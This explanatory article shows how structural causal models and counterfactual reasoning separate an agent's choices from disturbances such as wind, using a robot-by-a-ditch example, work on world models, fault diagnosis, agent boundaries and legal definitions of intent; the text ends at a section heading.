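# Was it the robot or the wind? Separating an agent's choices from environmental disturbances in an unintended outcome

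## The robot, the wind and the causal model

When an agent acts in an uncertain environment, the outcome depends partly on its choices and partly on disturbances, which are influences it did not choose, such as a gust of wind. After an unwanted outcome, people ask which of the two was behind it, in cases involving robots as well as in car crashes and failed medical treatments. A structural causal model makes this question precise. It has one equation for each variable the modeller wants to explain, and each equation gives that variable's value from its direct causes and a noise variable that represents chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* credits the method to work in computer science, econometrics, epidemiology, philosophy and statistics.

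In a small example, a robot must cross two exposed cells beside a ditch. The edge route runs along row 1, next to the ditch, and the longer inland route runs along row 2. At each of the two steps, a gust comes with probability 0.2, independently of the other step, and pushes the robot one row towards the ditch. The robot does not correct its course, and the episode ends if it falls in. The robot takes the edge route, and a gust at the first step pushes it into the ditch.

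One bystander points out that the robot had a safer route. Another says that without the gust, the robot would still have been in row 1 after the first step. They agree on all the facts, so more facts of the same kind will not settle their disagreement.

### The crossing as a Markov decision process

Engineers commonly describe an agent like this one with a Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on how agents learn from reward, defines a finite one by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the present state and action. The robot's states are its possible positions, including the ditch. It chooses "edge" or "inland" at the start, and after that it only goes straight on. "Edge" leads into the ditch with probability 0.2 and to row 1 of the first cell with probability 0.8. "Inland" leads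 to row 1 with probability 0.2 and to row 2 with probability 0.8. Rewards would record how bad a fall or a long detour is, but the calculations below don't use them.

"Markov" means that each state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The robot's positions meet this condition. From row 1 of the first cell, the robot's chance of falling at the next step is 0.2, whether it chose that row or a gust put it there.

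The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. This robot's policy is to take the edge route and then go straight on. Its failure to correct course is therefore due to the robot, not the wind. A robot built differently might steer back after being blown from row 2 into row 1.

Transition probabilities are enough for planning but not for looking back. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) point out that a Markov decision process, even with the record of one episode, doesn't determine what would have happened had the agent acted differently at some step. In the ditch example, the robot has a 0.2 chance of being pushed in row 1 and a 0.2 chance of being pushed in row 2. These probabilities don't determine whether the gust that struck the robot in row 1 would also have struck it in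 row 2.

### Moving the chance into its own variables

A structural causal model has a place for it. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, the model has four parts. The exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. The endogenous variables get theirs from the model's own equations. The other two parts are the equations themselves and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write a Markov decision process in this form with two main equations:

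S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t))

A(t) = policy(S(t))

S(t) is the state at step t, A(t) the action and U(t) the noise. For the robot, U(t) is 1 if a gust comes at step t and 0 otherwise. The function f subtracts U(t) from the row the robot has chosen or is keeping to. Row 0 is the ditch, and a robot in the ditch stays there. The positions and actions are endogenous, and the two gusts, U(1) and U(2), are exogenous.

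Fixing U makes the whole episode deterministic, because f and the policy are functions that always return the same output for the same inputs. Suppose U(1) = 1 and U(2) = 0. At the start, the robot's policy yields "edge", and f combines this with U(1) = 1 to return row 0. The only uncertainty about the crossing was in the values of U(1) and U(2), so anyone who knows them can compute the rest.

Several groups have built on this property. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a paper about several agents acting together, calls a full setting of the noise variables a "context". Choosing a context and solving the equations generates an entire trajectory. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, did much the same at DeepMind with trained agents in small grid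 worlds. In their simulator, the agent and the environment both depend on one random seed, so an analyst can rewind an episode, change one thing and rerun it with the same seed. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, use "scenarios" to mean noise variables that summarize everything the agent cannot influence. They also show that the rewriting is always possible, even when the agent sees only part of the state.

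Noise can also come from the agent itself. If the robot chose its route by tossing a coin, the policy equation would need its own noise variable, and Tsirtsis and colleagues include one. A bad toss would then be chance inside the robot. The robot at the ditch doesn't choose at random, so the policy represents only the robot's contribution and U represents only the wind's.

The last piece is the intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with a constant (Pearl 2013, *Structural counterfactuals*) and leaves the other equations as they are. To send the robot inland, we replace A(1) = policy(S(1)) with A(1) = inland. The gusts keep their probabilities, f stays the same, and the robot still goes straight on at step 2. Buesing and colleagues apply the same operation to a whole policy, replacing one rule with another. In the ditch example, the only real decision comes at the start, so changing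 the action has the same effect as changing the policy.

### The odds before the robot sets out

Two gusts that each either come or stay away make four possible cases.

| Gust at step 1 | Gust at step 2 | Probability | Edge route | Inland route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.64 | crosses | crosses |
| yes | no | 0.16 | falls at step 1 | crosses |
| no | yes | 0.16 | falls at step 2 | crosses |
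| yes | yes | 0.04 | falls at step 1 | falls at step 2 |

On the edge route, one gust is enough to make the robot fall, so the probability of a fall is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. On the inland route, the robot falls only if both gusts occur, so the probability is 0.04. These are interventional probabilities, meaning the chances of a fall if someone sets the route, before anything has happened.

The figures in the table need not match the frequencies in a logbook. If operators sent their robots inland only on the windiest days, the inland route could show more falls than the edge. Bareinboim and colleagues work through an invented medical case with the same problem. Doctors tend to give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, which in this population appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the rest. Of the patients who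 got it, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone got it, compared with 40 per cent if no one did. In the ditch example, the robot's route does not depend on the wind, so a long enough logbook covering both routes would match the table.

### What would have happened in this episode

Now that the robot has fallen, the question has changed from how risky the inland route is to whether the robot would have fallen this time if it had gone inland. The answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this same episode if something had been different.

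Such a claim seems odd because it supposes that the robot might have stayed dry in an episode in which it fell. Pearl explains this with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge the first, we hold Kennedy's death fixed and look for another killer. The second requires us to imagine history without Oswald's shot, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies. Pearl's three-step procedure uses the robot's fall as evidence about the wind, then no longer holds the fall fixed when working out what else could have happened.

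We first infer the noise from what happened, which Pearl calls abduction. The robot went from row 1 to row 0 at the first step. The function f produces that result only if U(1) = 1, so the first gust, which had probability 0.2 beforehand, is now certain. The episode ended before step 2 and the gusts are independent, so the fall gives no information about U(2), and the probability of a second gust is still 0.2.

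*Change the action.* Replace the equation for A(1) with A(1) = inland.

We now recompute the outcome with the robot starting in row 2. The first gust, which certainly came, moves it to row 1. If the second gust also comes, which has probability 0.2, the robot falls.

So the inland robot would have fallen with probability 0.2, not 0.04. The table gives the same answer. Only the two cases with a gust at step 1 fit what happened, and their probabilities, 0.16 and 0.04, add up to 0.2. The inland robot falls only in the case with probability 0.04, so its probability of falling given what happened is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2.

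The probability depends on what the record contains. If the log shows only that the robot fell somewhere along the edge route, three of the four cases remain possible and the probability is 0.04 divided by 0.36, or one in nine. If a wind gauge kept running after the fall and recorded the wind at step 2, the answer is yes or no. The 0.2 reflects only uncertainty about the weather at step 2.

It also depends on the assumption that the gust would still have come if the robot had been in row 2. The equations build this in by using the same U(1) for both routes. The assumption is reasonable for wind on open ground, but other causal models with the same transition probabilities don't make it.

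### Two right answers

The figures 0.04 and 0.2 are consistent because they average over different sets of weather. The first covers all the weather the robot might meet, and the second covers only the weather that is possible given where and when this robot fell. Someone choosing a route for tomorrow needs 0.04, since the first gust has not yet come. In an investigation of today's fall, the first gust has already happened, so the right figure is 0.2. Pearl calls these two kinds of question prospective and retrospective.

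Buesing and colleagues prove that averaging the counterfactual probability over all the episodes that might have occurred gives the interventional probability. In the ditch example, a robot on the edge route falls at step 1 with probability 0.2, and in those episodes the inland robot would have fallen with probability 0.2. In all other episodes there was no gust at step 1, so the inland robot would have crossed safely. The average is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the interventional probability of a fall on the inland route.

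Knowing the outcome can raise or lower the probability that a different choice would have succeeded. *What is a counterfactual*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a game in which a player bets on the roll of a die and wins if the bet is within one of the result. A bet on 4 wins half the time. But if the player bet on 2 and lost, the die must have shown 4, 5 or 6, so a bet on 4 would have won with probability two thirds. In the medical case, the probability falls. Giving the drug to everyone saves 25 per cent of patients, but it would have saved only about 2 per cent of those who went without it and died. Nearly all of them lacked the resistance that makes the drug work, and their deaths are evidence of that.

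Knowing the outcome can even change which action ranks best. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives a toy example with three states and two actions, in which one action is the better choice in every state before the outcome is known. The agent takes that action and ends up in the worst state. For that episode, the other action is now better, because repeating the first under the same noise would certainly produce the same bad result. An investigator would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent chose badly, since it chose well and was unlucky.

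Mixing up the two questions is a current problem in engineering. Driving world models are AI systems that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue, and their developers often say they can show what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the usual method does not do this. The model generates a continuation from the alternative manoeuvre and the footage up to the moment of decision, without the footage of what actually followed. If w is the state of the world, H the earlier footage and F the later footage, the method averages over p(w | H), which corresponds to the 0.04 above, but a counterfactual needs p(w | H, F), which corresponds to the 0.2.

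Zhang and colleagues tested two models on 186 cases in a driving simulator, where replaying a scene with a different manoeuvre shows what would have happened. In one type of case, a car emerges from a side street and the model must predict what the camera would have recorded had the test car accelerated. A score of 0 means the predicted video looks as if the event never happened, and 1 means it matches the true replay. The two models scored 0.38 and 0.31 overall, so their videos were closer to the version without the event. When the researchers carried the recorded evidence over into the new camera view, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Some of that gain is unsurprising because their method copies pixels from the real footage, so the low scores without it are more informative. The test covers only about a second of driving, and the other vehicles follow a script, so they don't react to the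 changed manoeuvre.

Zhang and colleagues list incident analysis and liability assessment among the uses for such queries, where the difference matters a good deal. A fresh simulation of the inland route would give a 4 per cent chance of a fall, so an investigator might tell the robot's owner that this route would almost certainly have saved it. The correct figure is 80 per cent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that without a sound inference about the background factors, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

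The retrospective figure, 0.2, has its own weakness because experiments cannot check it directly. Sending enough robots across can confirm the 0.36 and the 0.04, but no one can send the fallen robot back into the same gust by the other route, just as no one can test the same patient both with and without the treatment in Pearl's example. Outside a simulator, the accuracy of the 0.2 therefore depends on the equations used to calculate it.

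### Five questions in one

The question "Was it the robot or the wind?" could mean at least five different things, and the calculation so far has answered only part of it.

In the example, we are told that the robot went straight on and a gust pushed it into the ditch. An observer who had only a list of positions couldn't tell whether this had happened or the robot had steered into the ditch in still air, because both would appear as a move from row 1 to row 0.

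The equations contain the robot's policy but not its goal, so we can't tell from them what it intended. A robot might take the edge route because it was in a hurry or because it had some reason to want to end up in the ditch.

If the robot had gone inland, it would probably have crossed, which suggests that its choice of route was a cause of the fall. But a probability is hard to turn into a verdict about a single event, and the gust may also have been a cause. Philosophers and computer scientists have definitions of actual causation for such cases, including those in which a second cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had been absent.

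Choosing the edge raised the risk of a fall from 0.04 to 0.36. This increase was known before the robot moved, and it does not measure how much the robot's choice and the wind each contributed to this particular fall. Measuring those contributions also requires a baseline, an alternative to compare with what happened, such as the inland route instead of the edge route, or calm air instead of the gust.

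The causal model helps least in deciding who is responsible. It can supply the probability of a fall under each route and the counterfactual, but it does not include the engineer who wrote the policy, the operator who sent the robot out in gusty weather, or what either of them knew about the wind.

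## Telling action from disturbance in the record of an episode

A gust, the robot's own steering, a slipping wheel or a weak motor could have moved the robot from row 1 to row 0. Telling these causes apart requires a record of more than the robot's positions, and a decision about which parts of the machine count as the robot.

### From the policy to the ground

The chosen action is what the policy produced in one particular situation, in this case "edge", which amounts to an order to drive along row 1. If the policy tosses a coin between the routes, the chosen action depends on the toss as well. The body then carries out the order, more or less accurately, and the path it drives, leaving the wind aside, is the executed action. Last comes the outside disturbance, the gust. As equations:

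C(t) = policy(S(t), N(t))

E(t) = body(C(t), M(t))

S(t+1) = f(S(t), E(t), U(t))

C(t) is the chosen action, N(t) the coin toss, E(t) the executed action, M(t) whatever goes wrong in the motors and wheels, and U(t) the gust. In the simpler equations, A(t) stood for both C(t) and E(t), which was fine as long as the robot executed the chosen action exactly.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, divide an agent in much the same way, into one component that picks a target action and another that adds a random error to it. Their examples are darts and baseball pitching, where spectators see where the throw lands but not where the player aimed. A dart in the 5 may be a poor throw at the neighbouring 20 or an accurate throw at a badly chosen target, and one throw isn't enough to tell which. Their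 method keeps a large set of candidate players, each with its own accuracy and quality of judgement, and after every throw it gives more weight to the candidates likely to have produced that throw. It also needs the value of each landing spot, because it estimates the aim from where a player with a given quality of judgement would aim.

A robot's software can log its own commands, so nobody has to guess what it was trying to do. The study *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) uses a robot that has to put a water bottle in the bin. In a "slip", it attempts the right task but fails to open its gripper and pushes the bottle. In one of the "mistakes", it throws away a stapler. A command log would distinguish the slip from the mistake. The outcome can also differ from the command for agents without bodies. In the textbook chapter *Agents and Environments*, a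 purchasing agent orders 12 rolls of paper, but the shop may have run out.

For the robot at the ditch, three instruments go a long way: a command log, counters on the wheels and a wind gauge.

| What put the robot in the ditch | Command | Wheels turned | Wind gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a gust | keep to row 1 | as commanded | gust |
| a slipping wheel | keep to row 1 | as commanded | calm |
| a weak motor | keep to row 1 | one too slowly | calm |
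| the policy | turn towards the ditch | as commanded | calm |

The gust and the slipping wheel leave identical records if there is no gauge. None of the three instruments can detect a random choice inside the policy, since the log contains only the resulting command.

The record also has to go back far enough to include any decision that could have caused the failure. If the robot falls at step 2, the failure becomes visible there, but the only real decision came at the start. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found this to be a practical problem for AI agents that revise a robot's policy after each failure. In a tool-hanging task, an agent that got feedback once per episode kept rewriting the final reaching stage, and its policy succeeded in only 7 per cent of new trials. In a syringe-packing task, where the final state shows what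 went wrong, the same kind of feedback led to a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent.

### Where the robot ends

Suppose the air is still and the robot is driving along row 1 as ordered. The wheel nearer the ditch runs onto wet grass and spins without gripping. The other wheel keeps driving, so the robot turns into the ditch.

Whether we attribute the outcome to the robot or its surroundings depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the control software, it gave the right command and the slip was an outside disturbance, just as a gust would have been. If the agent is the whole machine, it drove itself into a ditch in calm weather. The facts of the episode are the same in both cases, and nobody chose the slip. In the second case, the equations group M(t) with the policy instead of the wind.

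Sutton and Barto usually draw the boundary between agent and environment well inside the robot's physical body, so that motors, linkages and sensors belong to the environment. The exact boundary still depends on what counts as an action, which in their framework can be a motor voltage or a high-level decision. The program that translates "keep to row 1" into voltages is part of the agent if actions are voltages, but it can be outside the agent if the action is "edge".

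Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take this much further. They repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. They add that one could draw a learning program's boundary to include its random number generator or leave it out. If the coin-tossing robot includes its generator, it makes a random choice, but if the generator is outside, the robot receives "heads" as an input and follows a fixed rule. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent at all depends on such commitments, which they call arbitrary.

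Calling the boundary between agent and environment "arbitrary" seems too strong for an investigation, because the question being investigated often determines the boundary even when the facts don't. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a division between agent and environment as a table, with a row for each act the agent can freely choose and a column for each state of the environment. The ditch example gives two rows, edge and inland, and four columns for the combinations of gusts. A possible slip can easily be added as extra columns. Putting it on the agent's side would require a row such as "edge, with a slip", which the robot can't choose. So if the question is whether the robot chose well, the slip counts as part of the environment, like the wind. A buyer comparing two machines has a different question, and would count bad tyres against the robot.

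The boundary between agent and environment also affects the figures. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald note that execution error could be included in the transition probabilities, but then each agent has its own Markov decision process in the same surroundings. Two robots with different tyres would face different environments on the same wet path, and a statement that the environment caused 30 per cent of falls would mean something different for each. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) similarly argues that value functions, the expected rewards from each state that learning algorithms estimate, are not uniquely defined until the boundary is fixed. An investigator should therefore fix the boundary before looking at the result, and state it along with the verdict.

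### A gust the robot could have seen coming

The robot can't stop a gust, but it may be able to sense one coming, and its policy then determines how it responds.

Suppose a sensor accurately forecasts, before the robot sets off, whether a gust will come at step 1, and the robot goes inland if so and takes the edge otherwise. It then falls in two cases. Either gusts come at both steps, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or a gust comes only at step 2, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total probability of a fall is 0.20, compared with 0.36 for a robot that always takes the edge. If the forecast covers both steps and the robot goes inland whenever it includes a gust, the probability of a fall drops to 0.04. That is as safe as always going inland, and the robot makes the detour in only 36 per cent of crossings.

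The wind is the same in all these cases, so the differences between 0.36, 0.20 and 0.04 are due to the policy and the information it uses.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides that preceded the joint paper, defines an event as "observable" for an agent if, for any two of its options, the agent also has the option of doing one when the event occurs and the other when it does not. In one example, the agent can only carry an umbrella or leave it at home, whatever the weather. Rain is then not observable, because "umbrella only if it rains" isn't among the options. The first gust is likewise not observable for the original robot, but it is for a robot with a working forecast. If the robot with the forecast takes the edge anyway, its record will contain the same gust and the same fall but a different failure. To identify that failure, an investigator needs a log of what the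 sensors showed when the robot chose.

A forecast also complicates the counterfactual, because U(1) now affects the outcome both by pushing the robot and by changing which route it takes. To ask what would have happened in calm air, we have to specify whether the forecast would have been calm too.

One can also test how a policy responds to a disturbance by introducing one deliberately. Déletang and colleagues did this in a T-shaped maze where a tile at the start, grass or sand, indicated which end held the reward. They compared an agent with an internal memory to one without. When undisturbed, both reached the correct end in at least about 98 per cent of runs, so watching them did not reveal how they differed. The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with a memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without one,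 the probability was 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, because it had relied on which wall it was next to in order to keep track of the cue. Both agents received the same push, so the difference in outcome came from the agents.

### Working out the push from the motion

A wind gauge is the simplest way to recover a disturbance, but it measures wind speed, and the equations require the distance the wind moved the robot. A gauge on a mast fifty metres away may also miss a gust at the ditch.

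The alternative is to predict where the robot should have gone and subtract. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, use a motion equation in which the disturbance is simply added on. In simplified notation:

x(t+1) = m(x(t), a(t)) + w(t)

Here x is the position, a the action, m the motion model and w the disturbance. Rearranging gives the disturbance as a residual, the part of the motion that the model did not predict:

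w(t) = x(t+1) − m(x(t), a(t))

In the ditch example, the model predicts row 1 and the record shows row 0, so w = 0 − 1 = −1, a push of one row towards the ditch. For a log in metres, suppose a robot is driving parallel to the ditch, 1.50 metres from it. The model predicts the same distance a second later, but the logged distance is 0.90 metres, so the residual is 0.90 − 1.50 = −0.60 metres.

Attributing that to wind requires some trust in the model, because the residual contains everything the model left out. If tests show that a gust of the recorded strength moves the robot 0.45 metres, the other 0.15 must come from the wheels, the ground or an error in the position sensor. If the model ignores a worn tyre that drags the robot 0.10 metres towards the ditch every second, the residual will include that steady drift, and an investigator could mistake it for a light breeze. A few runs on a calm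 day would show that the wind isn't causing it.

The residual w(t) also depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. If a(t) is the commanded action, w(t) includes the effects of a weak motor as well as those of the wind. Using the wheels' measured rotation as a(t) removes the motor's error from w(t), but not wheel slip.

A large residual shows when something happened and how far it moved the robot, but not what caused it. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a system for flying and wheeled robots that isolates the moment of the disturbance and then asks a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text, for the cause. Asking such a model for possible hazards every four seconds produced 30 to 40 candidates in a 40-second episode with a single true cause, so fewer than 5 per cent of them were right. When the system isolated the moment first, the best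 model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.96 on a measure that equals 1 when the true cause always ranks first. The comparison is a little unfair to the first method, since a list of hazards is meant to prevent failures, but it shows that the cause is much easier to identify once the time of the disturbance is known.

### Running the episode again

In a simulator, nobody has to infer the gust, because the program computed it from a random seed, a starting number that determines all its later "random" numbers. Running the program again with the same seed and a different action should reproduce the same weather.

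Déletang and colleagues replayed episodes in this way, and could also generate new ones by changing the seed. Their counterfactual example, however, covers a case where replay isn't possible. Two rooms each contain a red and a green reward, and a gate to one of them opens at random. An unknown agent goes through the open gate and takes the red reward, and the analyst wants to know whether it would have taken red if the other gate had opened. Resetting the episode would show this, but Déletang and colleagues assumed that the analyst had no access to the agent, as with a company's proprietary system. They trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green, recorded how each behaved, and initially treated the unknown agent as equally likely to be either type. Seeing it take red raised the probability that it was the red-seeking type to 0.996. The probability that it would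 also have taken red behind the other gate was 0.992.

Here the unknown was the agent's policy, whereas in the ditch case it was the wind. The figure is high largely because of the assumption that only two types of agent exist. An agent that took whichever reward was nearer would fit neither type. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that such a claim requires a suitable population of similar agents.

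Even with full access to a simulator, using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same gusts. Suppose the program draws numbers between 0 and 1 and produces a gust whenever the number is below 0.2. The seed gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.70, in that order. On the edge route, 0.12 produces a gust and the robot falls. On the inland route, 0.12 and 0.15 should produce two gusts, enough to make the robot fall there too. But say the inland code first draws a number to decide whether there is a stone on the path. That uses up 0.12, leaving 0.15 and 0.70 for the wind, so only one gust comes and the robot crosses. Because the extra draw changed the wind, the investigator wrongly concludes that the inland route would have saved the robot.

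*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) analyses this fault in epidemic simulations. In its example, a vaccine saves one person from infection, so the program never draws that person's incubation time. The next person's infection then depends on a different random number, although that person's risk has not changed. Each run is still a valid sample of what might happen, and averages over many runs remain correct, but the comparison between two paired runs goes wrong.

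They propose computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "gust, step 1", so that extra draws elsewhere don't affect it. As a check, they suggest adding a placebo that uses up random numbers but should not change the outcomes. If the outcomes do change, the events are no longer getting the same random numbers, though unchanged outcomes don't prove that they are.

Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can write the labels automatically, because a label is a claim about what counts as the same event. In their example, a patient meets a different health worker in the second run. One can attach the chance of infection to the appointment, so that it carries over, or to the particular pair of people, so that it does not. Similarly, a gust labelled by time alone hits the robot on either route, whereas labelling it by time and row gives the inland robot newly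 drawn weather. The probability that this robot would have fallen then goes from 0.2 back to 0.04, though both versions fit the same data.

Replay can also trace a failure to part of the robot's policy, the trained network that controls it. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) treats a failed run as a structural causal model whose variables are the network's internal components. The analyst changes one component, holds chosen others at their recorded values, and checks whether the failure still occurs.

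### Several suspects at once

Without a replay or a wind gauge, an investigator may have to weigh the explanations against each other. Suppose a robot is in a ditch and a gust initially seems four times as likely as a slip, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The log shows a spike in wheel speed that occurs in nine out of ten slips but only one in ten gusts. Multiplying each weight by the matching frequency gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the gust and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the slip. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69, so the slip is now the more likely explanation.

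Han and colleagues use Bayes' rule to diagnose faults in a robot's vision. They treat each possible fault as an intervention in a structural causal model, which means they set the fault by hand, work out what the robot's internal checks would then show, and compare that with what the checks do show. They test this in a simulation of a spacecraft with one camera circling an asteroid. The camera may be rotating because of an unwanted torque, its lens may have broken, or the lighting may be too harsh to show any features. Six checks, including image sharpness and the number of recognisable points, respond differently to the three faults. The researchers sampled 30 scenarios for each fault to learn what the checks would show.

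The spacecraft only observes in one version, while in the other it also turns in whichever way should best separate the remaining explanations, with a penalty for straying too far from its planned path. When the faults were severe, every method identified them within 0.4 seconds, including a simple set of fixed thresholds, so the causal analysis added little. When the faults were mild, only the version that chose its movements diagnosed them correctly. The observing version missed the unwanted rotation, and random movements did worse than chosen ones.

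These results come from simulation, and the method assumes that only one fault is present at a time. That assumption could fail badly at the ditch, since a gust that takes weight off a wheel may also make the wheel slip. A robot can only test itself like this while the episode is still running. Afterwards, investigators can try the wheel on wet grass, but they can no longer test the gust.

### Bad luck or a wrong model of the wind

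Even a complete record of commands, wheel movements and wind does not show whether the robot took the edge because its model of the wind was wrong.

Suppose the model gives a gust a probability of 0.05 at each step, when the true figure is 0.2. The model's probability of a fall on the edge route is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, when the true one is 0.36. A single fall doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the robot would fall about once in ten crossings even if 0.0975 were correct. The fall is still evidence for the higher gust rate, which makes it about 3.7 times as likely (0.36 / 0.0975). If the record shows that the fall came at step 1, the higher rate makes that 4 times as likely (0.2 / 0.05).

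A few more crossings can make the evidence much stronger. Three falls in five crossings have a probability of about 19 per cent at the higher gust rate and less than 1 per cent at the lower one, which favours the higher rate by about 25 to 1. The conclusion also depends on how likely each rate seemed beforehand. Someone who had thought the lower rate ten times as likely would give the higher one a probability of 27 per cent after one fall and 72 per cent after three in five.

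Whether the error affected the robot's choice depends on how bad a fall is. If a fall is as bad as five inland detours, the robot's model gives an expected loss of 5 × 0.0975 = 0.49 detours for the edge route and 1 + 5 × 0.0025 = 1.01 for the inland route, so the edge looks better. At the true gust rate the expected losses are 1.8 and 1.2, and the robot should go inland. The false belief changes the choice only if a fall is as bad as about 3.1 to 10.5 detours. Below that range the edge route is better at either gust rate, and above it the inland route is. Whether anyone is to blame for the belief is a separate question.

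*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies how an agent should revise its causal model after a surprise. The agent assigns a probability to each of several models, acts on them and observes the result. If any model it takes seriously could have produced that result, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If none could, the result is "inexplicable", and the agent switches to other beliefs that it holds in reserve.

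Disagreement about how often gusts occur is the milder case. Halpern and colleagues assume that the agent knows how the noise is distributed, so different gust rates have to be written as different equations. For example, the noise could be a whole number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, with one model producing a gust when the number is below 20 and the other when it is below 5. Both models allow falls, so a run of falls would make the second model less probable but never rule it out. A robot whose model contained no wind at all would have to abandon that model after one fall.

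Halpern and colleagues' example of the second kind is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor's model has no variable for people breeding snakes to collect the money. When the snake population goes up, the model can't account for it, so the governor adopts a better model and withdraws the bounty. The switch is easier because Halpern and colleagues give the governor the true model as the reserve. Their framework doesn't explain where a good reserve model comes from.

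Some errors never produce a surprise. In another of their examples, a tribe believes that the sun rises only because of its daily ritual. The tribe never skips the ritual, so every sunrise fits the belief. Similarly, a robot that wrongly believed the ground along row 1 was crumbling would always go inland and never get the evidence that could correct its belief.

Chance can also keep an agent from ever settling on an action. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between right and left and considers only two models. In one, right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent; in the other, the rates are reversed. In truth, both succeed 50 per cent of the time. When the agent keeps going right, it succeeds half the time, as the second model predicts, so it switches to left. There it also succeeds half the time, as the first model predicts, so it switches back,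 and it goes on switching forever. More data doesn't help, because neither model is true. In an extension, Halpern and colleagues let an agent suspect that its models are incomplete and value discovering something it can't foresee, which gives it a reason to try other actions.

*LEAF* (2026) describes a robotics case in which it would have helped to suspect an obstruction. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, controlled a robot that had to sort red and blue cubes into two boxes, and a nearly invisible lid covered the blue box. On the first attempt, the agent located everything by colour, which can't reveal a clear lid, and reported that it had finished. On a retry, a fresh agent knew that the first attempt had failed. It recalibrated its camera model and checked the position of the box, but did not consider that something might be blocking the opening. The agent changed how it handled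 the box only after the researchers told it the cause. The lid would have stopped every attempt, so the failure was not a matter of luck.

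## When an outcome counts as unintended

If the robot's owner says the robot didn't plan to end up in the ditch, the owner could mean that it wasn't trying to get there, that it didn't expect to, or that it knew it might fall and took the edge route anyway. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and the record of the fall doesn't show which are true.

### Aim, surprise and accepted risk

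Suppose four robots take the edge route, meet the same gust at step 1 and fall.

| Robot | Reason for taking the edge | Chance of a fall in its own model | The fall was |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows the true gust rate | shorter route | 0.36 | an accepted risk |
| thinks gusts have probability 0.05 | shorter route | 0.0975 | a smaller accepted risk |
| has no wind in its model | shorter route | 0 | unexpected |
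| wants to be in the ditch | best chance of falling | 0.36 | its aim |

Criminal law draws similar distinctions because the seriousness of an offence often depends on them. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) compares the levels of intent in English law with those in the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted. Under the Code, people act purposely if the result is their "conscious object", knowingly if they are aware it is practically certain to follow, and recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. They act negligently if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed.

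The probability of a result doesn't show whether someone aimed at it. Ashton repeats the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will probably miss. If it hits, the assassin still intended the killing. Likewise, the fourth robot aims for the ditch even though it will probably cross safely.

Conversely, a result can be almost certain without being the aim. A plane's owner who plants a bomb on board to collect the insurance may not want to kill the passengers. English law can still treat their deaths as obliquely intended, because they are a virtually certain side effect. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability is above some high threshold, given either the action or the success of the plan. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance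 of going off, since the passengers will die if the owner's plan works.

The first robot's fall meets neither condition. A probability of 0.36 is far from virtual certainty, and if the robot's plan works, it reaches the other side without falling. The robot may still have been reckless, but that depends on whether the risk was reasonable, and its causal model contains no standard for judging that.

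### Holding the outcome fixed

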